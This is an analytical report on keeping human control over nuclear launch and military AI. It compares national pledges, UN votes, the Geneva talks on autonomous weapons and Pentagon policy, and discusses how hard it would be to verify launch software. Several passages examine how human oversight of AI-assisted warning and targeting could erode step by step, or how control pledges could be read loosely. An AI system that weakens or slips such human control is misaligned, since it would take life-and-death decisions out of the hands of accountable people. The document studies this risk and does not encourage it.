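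The second designation remains in force. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026) suggests in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed similar rulings before. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, repeated that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. He said its terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, whereas most accounts list only two prohibited uses (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

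The Pentagon's concern about control would be especially strong for a launch system, since a commander could not depend on a deterrent that a company might switch off. (In the Anthropic case, the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the deployed government version, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.)

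The supplier must therefore fulfil most of its duties before delivery. It should disclose known faults and decline the contract if it thinks the product is too unreliable for the job. A refusal may achieve little by itself, since the government can find another supplier, and a company's view of its own product may reflect its commercial interests. But a written warning would make it much harder for a commander to claim later that nobody could have known about the danger.

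Suppliers will be less willing to give such warnings if they expect to be punished for them. Seventeen former national security officials argued similarly in an October court filing that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

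### Must the decision be a person's?

Some critics would object to an automatic launcher even if it were reliable and everyone knew who was responsible for it. They think only a person can understand the moral weight of a decision to kill, so a machine should not make that decision, whatever the results.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller criticised this view in a 2023 article on autonomous weapons. He argued that a weapon does not decide to kill in the way a person does, because people program it and determine what kinds of targets it will attack. He also objected that the view would require banning such weapons even if they reduced civilian deaths. Heller concluded that "humans are the problem, not the solution", because soldiers have many biases that make it hard for them to follow the laws of war.

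Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that critics do not have to believe that people are good, or that machines decide as people do. They worry that a machine is taking over a role that used to depend on human judgement. Choosing a category of targets in advance is different from deciding to attack a particular one, since nobody can know beforehand everything the weapon will hit. Even a soldier who fires into an area without seeing who is there understands what it means to kill someone.

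They also accuse Heller of comparing real people with an imaginary machine. Actual AI targeting systems work with poor data and can turn the people who use them into part of the process. They cite a system whose users could approve up to 80 targets an hour.

Heller's point about results is a serious problem for the absolute version of the objection. If a machine prevented most nuclear wars, insisting on a human decision could lead to millions of deaths, and it is hard to see how the moral value of that decision could outweigh them. But no one has shown that a machine would do this, and evidence that it would rarely launch by mistake would be very hard to collect. Schwarz and Renic's complaint about imaginary machines therefore applies even more strongly to nuclear launch than to battlefield weapons, some of which have a record in combat.

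The idea that a person can recognise the value of each life is less persuasive for strategic decisions than on a battlefield, because a president who picks a war plan from a list does not consider the victims individually. But the president can refuse to retaliate. Engineers could try to write a rule for when to show mercy, but an enemy that learned of the rule might be less afraid to attack.

Heller's argument that weapons only carry out what people have programmed also creates a problem for supporters of automation. If the launcher is just a tool, the leader who switches it on cannot blame the machine for what follows. The leader has agreed in advance to kill everyone it might kill, including anyone killed because of a false alarm, and should have to justify that decision as they would a launch order.

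## What have states promised, and what do the promises leave out?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed the principle that people should control nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association, which collects these statements, lists none from Israel or North Korea. In January 2021 an American government commission on AI recommended stating plainly that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Most governments have chosen looser wording. Some of their promises cover only the decision to launch, while others also cover the information used to make it.

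### The pledges compared

| Who and when | What they promised | The decision to launch | The information behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, posture review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Yes | Yes |
| United States, section 1638 of the 2025 defence act | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions | Only carrying it out | No |
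| United States, report to the nuclear treaty conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Britain, defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever the use of AI | Yes | Not expressly |
| Britain, France and the United States, August 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Yes | Yes |
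| Russia, report to the nuclear treaty conference, 2026 | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Yes | Possibly |
| China, white paper, November 2025 | Humans take "ultimate responsibility", and relevant weapons stay under human control | By implication | No |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | No |
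| India, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" | Yes | No |
| Pakistan, statement to the UN | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Not in this statement |

The broadest wording is in a working paper that Britain, France and the United States submitted in 2022 to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. This wording covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision, so people should be involved in judging a warning as well as in ordering a launch. The same phrase appears in the outcome document of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, and Pakistan also endorsed that document. France cited the 2022 commitment in its report to the 2026 treaty conference.

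Section 1638 is narrower, because its principle of human action covers only what follows the president's decision. A machine could shape the president's whole briefing without breaching it. But Section 1638 is the only entry in the table that a legislature has passed, so a president could not drop it just by issuing a new policy paper.

The Trump administration's 2026 report still promises a human in the loop "for informing" the president, but the 2022 review promised one for *all actions critical to* informing the president. On a strict reading, one officer who passes on an AI-written summary might satisfy the newer promise. The change may be unintentional, and the 2026 report did add "in all cases".

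Russia told the UN in December 2024 that human control was an important constraint on weapons with AI. It also opposed using the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the term has no clear definition in international law. The objection is fair, but Russia's own phrase, "a decisive role", is no clearer.

China's white paper is more about who is responsible for a weapon than who decides to fire it, so China's clearest commitment on nuclear use is the statement Xi made with Biden. Pakistan supports the principle and urges all nuclear-armed states to adopt it, but this is not quite a promise about its own forces. India repeated its position at the UN on 19 October 2026. According to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), India's delegate said that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and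 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

In September 2026 a proposal emerged for the United States and China to set up an alert system for AI problems that could threaten national security. Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, cites it in ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) as a sign that concern about AI now crosses political blocs. Such a system could help if one country's software malfunctioned and the other mistook the result for an attack. But it would not settle what the two countries' presidents meant by human control in 2024.

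### Why did they vote against their own principle?

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In the resolution, which is not legally binding, member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons have been eliminated. They also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

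The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Yet its preamble quotes the pledge by France and Britain and the joint statement by the United States and China.

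*Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, gives the reasons governments offered. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-armed states had done so among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, and China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Pakistan wanted the resolution to also cover risks outside nuclear command, and to recognise that nuclear-armed states differ in how they manage their systems and how much they disclose.

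The complaint about benefits is accurate. The preamble mentions malfunctions, hacking, hallucinations and shorter response times. The only benefits it lists concern disarmament, such as better verification, and it does not mention that AI might filter out false alarms. Still, this seems a weak reason to vote against a demand that all three governments say they already meet.

The scope of the demand may have mattered more. A government that promises to keep people involved in "critical" actions can decide for itself which actions are critical. The Assembly demanded human control over the systems as a whole, and a critic could apply that demand to any automated sensor or message-sorting program. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their behaviour.

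The American vote on a broader resolution about military AI supports this reading. The Assembly adopted that resolution on the same day by 167 votes to 5. The United States opposed it, although it had voted for a similar text in 2024. The American delegation feared "creating a global governance regime" that would centralise control of the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Britain and France did not oppose the broader resolution, so they probably had a more specific objection to the nuclear one.

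Some supporters had the opposite worry, that promising to keep people in control could make nuclear weapons seem more acceptable. Zimbabwe (2025) said it had voted in favour "not as a license for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons".

The resolution put the subject back on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, but by early December there was no clear report of a vote on a successor resolution. That June, governments held a three-day exchange of views on military AI in Geneva, the first such gathering under UN auspices (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). In the Assembly's disarmament committee that autumn, the United States argued that the UN was the wrong place to debate military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

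At their first review conference, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons went further, calling on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warning about AI in early-warning systems as well as in command. But all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

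News reports about a possible treaty on "killer robots" usually refer to separate talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular non-nuclear arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Even a strict agreement there would not stop a state from automating a nuclear launch.

In November 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, the convention's review conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. According to Yeni Şafak, most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference used "develop" instead.

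Anews reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately, as 163 states had called for at the General Assembly the month before. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts now have a deadline but may spend the two years on a non-binding document.

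The talks still affect the nuclear debate, because much of the language diplomats use there about human control comes from them. Su and colleagues warn that states interpret this language differently even for conventional weapons, and that states disagree about whether the same principles can apply to nuclear weapons. If the experts include them, an agreement could also limit some conventional weapons that might threaten an enemy's nuclear forces.

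### American rules for conventional weapons

The American nuclear pledges do not cover conventional weapons. The main policy for those is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander might choose an area, a type of target and a time limit, and then let the weapon find and attack targets by itself. Reviewers could decide that this was enough human judgement for an attack on radars at sea but too little for one in a city. The directive is an internal policy that the defence secretary can rewrite without a vote in Congress, and it exempts cyber capabilities. The Pentagon also has no agreed way to decide which weapons count as autonomous. According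 to Just Security, it could solve this problem by updating its definitions without rewriting the whole policy.

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its separate doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. The doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon did not publish it. Bloomberg News reviewed a copy and found a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter describes current systems as having a human in the loop and envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

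The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice and the new chapter was about the future, so both accounts can be true, but they show how quickly a military can come to treat human approval as temporary.

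In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). According to Bloomberg, a presidential memorandum released that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. That put the deadline in early September. There was no public sign of a new directive by early December, although the Pentagon could have issued one quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

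The Pentagon's plans for using such weapons were moving faster. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* adds that the Army has orders to speed up work on autonomous combat vehicles and weapons for use by the 2028 financial year. These plans don't concern nuclear launch, but they do mean that the armed forces may buy autonomous weapons and organise around them before the Pentagon has settled the rules for them.

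### What counts as human control?

The automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2024 is a useful test of the nuclear pledges. In this mode, a machine would identify an attack and launch the response the president had already chosen for such an attack.

The American pledge probably rules this out. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop requires an operator to select and authorise specific targets, and the 2026 pledge applies in all cases. A supporter could still argue that the president had authorised the targets when choosing the responses.

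Other pledges would be easier to reconcile with automatic launch. A British prime minister who could switch off an automatic launch system might claim to have kept "human political control". A Chinese leader could accept "ultimate responsibility" for whatever the system did. An Indian prime minister might say that switching it on was the human decision. None of these governments has suggested such a reading, and all would probably reject it today, but the wording of their pledges would not prevent a later government from adopting it.

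Su and colleagues note that one government might take human control to mean a human in the loop, and another a human on the loop. If nobody could reach the president during a short crisis, these arrangements could lead to opposite results.

Governments do not agree on what "nuclear command, control and communications" includes. According to Su and colleagues, the American definition covers the infrastructure for monitoring events, planning, making decisions and directing forces, while in China the term refers mainly to the software and applications in technical command systems. Both governments could therefore make the same promise to control "nuclear command, control and communications" but apply it to different systems.

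### Warning, advice and attacks without nuclear weapons

Britain, France and the United States have promised human involvement in actions "critical to informing" a launch decision, but none has published a list of those actions. Detecting a launch presumably qualifies. It is less clear whether the phrase covers using a program to summarise intelligence about an enemy's mood, or to choose which reports reach an analyst.

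The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it analyse vast amounts of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). This analysis could be harmless or could shape a president's view of an attack, depending on what the software does. The paper also warns that faster work could weaken human oversight of war plans years before anyone has to choose between those plans.

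Geiss sees the same difficulty at the UN. He told reporters that AI was spreading into early warning, intelligence and reconnaissance, and that it was hard to say "at which point we're actually really losing control". A government could lose control gradually by adding one useful program at a time, without ever deciding to hand over anything important.

The nuclear pledges also don't cover conventional or cyber attacks that could start a nuclear war. Su and colleagues describe how AI can help non-nuclear weapons find and strike an enemy's nuclear command sites, and how states without nuclear weapons could also acquire this ability. Nuclear-armed states have begun to include such threats in their doctrines. An autonomous program that disabled a warning satellite might therefore provoke a nuclear response, even if the country using it had kept every promise about its own nuclear weapons.

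This makes Pakistan's objection to the UN resolution easier to understand. In May 2025 it had to judge incoming Indian missiles that used AI-based guidance, and a pledge about who launched India's nuclear weapons would not have helped. A wider promise might require a person to approve any attack on another state's nuclear forces, warning systems or command posts, including cyberattacks. Militaries would object that some of these sites also direct conventional operations, and that promising to treat them differently would protect them in a war. An attacker also may not know that a satellite or cable serves the nuclear forces.

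### Could anyone check the software?

Inspectors can count missiles because missiles are large and hard to hide. They have no similar way to check whether a person controls a launch system, since an automatic mode might be only a software setting. A command post would look the same from a satellite whether that setting was on or off.

Suppose Russia let American engineers read the code of its launch system. They would still have to confirm that the same code was running in the command posts, that no other computer could send a launch order, and that nobody would change anything after they left. They could check the code with a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the program that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the program. But a match on one computer would not rule out a second one elsewhere. If the system used a learned model, the engineers might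 not be able to tell how it would respond to an unusual alarm, even if they had the complete program.

Russia would also have a good reason to refuse inspection, since the inspectors might learn how to fool or disable its system. The United States would have the same fear about letting Russian engineers inspect its own system.

Watching the crews would not show whether a launch depends on them either. An observer at a Soviet missile base in the 1980s could have seen officers practising a launch that required two people, but the same missiles could also have launched on a signal from one of Perimeter's command rockets, without any action by the crew.

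The UN resolution only asks governments to tell other states voluntarily about their policies and how they carry them out, without compromising national security. The Arms Control Association reported in July 2026 that the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to put the principle of human control into practice or enforce it.

Other states can see some things that affect a country's pressure to automate, such as whether its missiles are on mobile launchers or its submarines are in port. A country that can safely wait has less reason to build an automatic launch system. But these observations are only evidence about its motives, and it could still have such a system.

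As with the threat of a dead hand, other states mostly have to take the government's word.

### Is an unverifiable pledge worth having?

A country's pledge might help other states judge how it controls its weapons. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has secretly automated its launch decision. The analyst also thinks a government without such a system would pledge human control 95 percent of the time, and a government with one would do so 80 percent of the time, because refusing would look suspicious. The pledge should then lower the analyst's estimate only from 10 percent to about 8.6 percent.

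The pledge can have more effect inside the government that makes it. An officer who wants to propose an automatic launcher has to explain why the country should abandon its public position. A legislator can ask whether a new contract is consistent with the pledge, and an engineer can cite it when refusing an instruction. These checks don't require foreign inspectors, but they do require people inside the government who are free to object, and an official in Moscow or Beijing may have much less freedom to do so than one in London.

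RSIS similarly argues that the UN resolution gives states a common reference point and a place to develop clearer rules, which is useful because nuclear-armed states disclose so little about their command systems. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) is more sceptical, citing great-power rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

Arms control promises made without inspections have a mixed record. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents separately announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. Both countries withdrew large numbers without any agreed inspections, although American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised. The Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, and then secretly built up a huge biological weapons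 programme.

In 1991 both governments already wanted to remove the weapons. Most pledges on human control probably also match what governments already want, since few leaders want a machine that could start a war without them. The pledge is weakest when it comes from a government that fears losing its leaders or its missiles in a first strike, because that government has the strongest motive to automate and an enemy would have the most reason to doubt its word.

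An empty pledge can also do harm if governments treat the problem as solved. They might stop discussing early warning and cyber attacks because everyone has already promised to keep a human in the loop. This risk is a reason to make the promises more specific, but withdrawing them would gain nothing and would remove a small obstacle to automation.

It is also easier to prove that a government has broken a specific promise than a vague one. Outsiders learned how Perimeter worked largely because people who had designed and operated it talked about it. If a government had promised that no equipment could send a launch order without a person's action at that moment, one engineer with a circuit diagram could show that the promise was false. It would be hard to prove with any document that human judgement had stopped playing "a decisive role".
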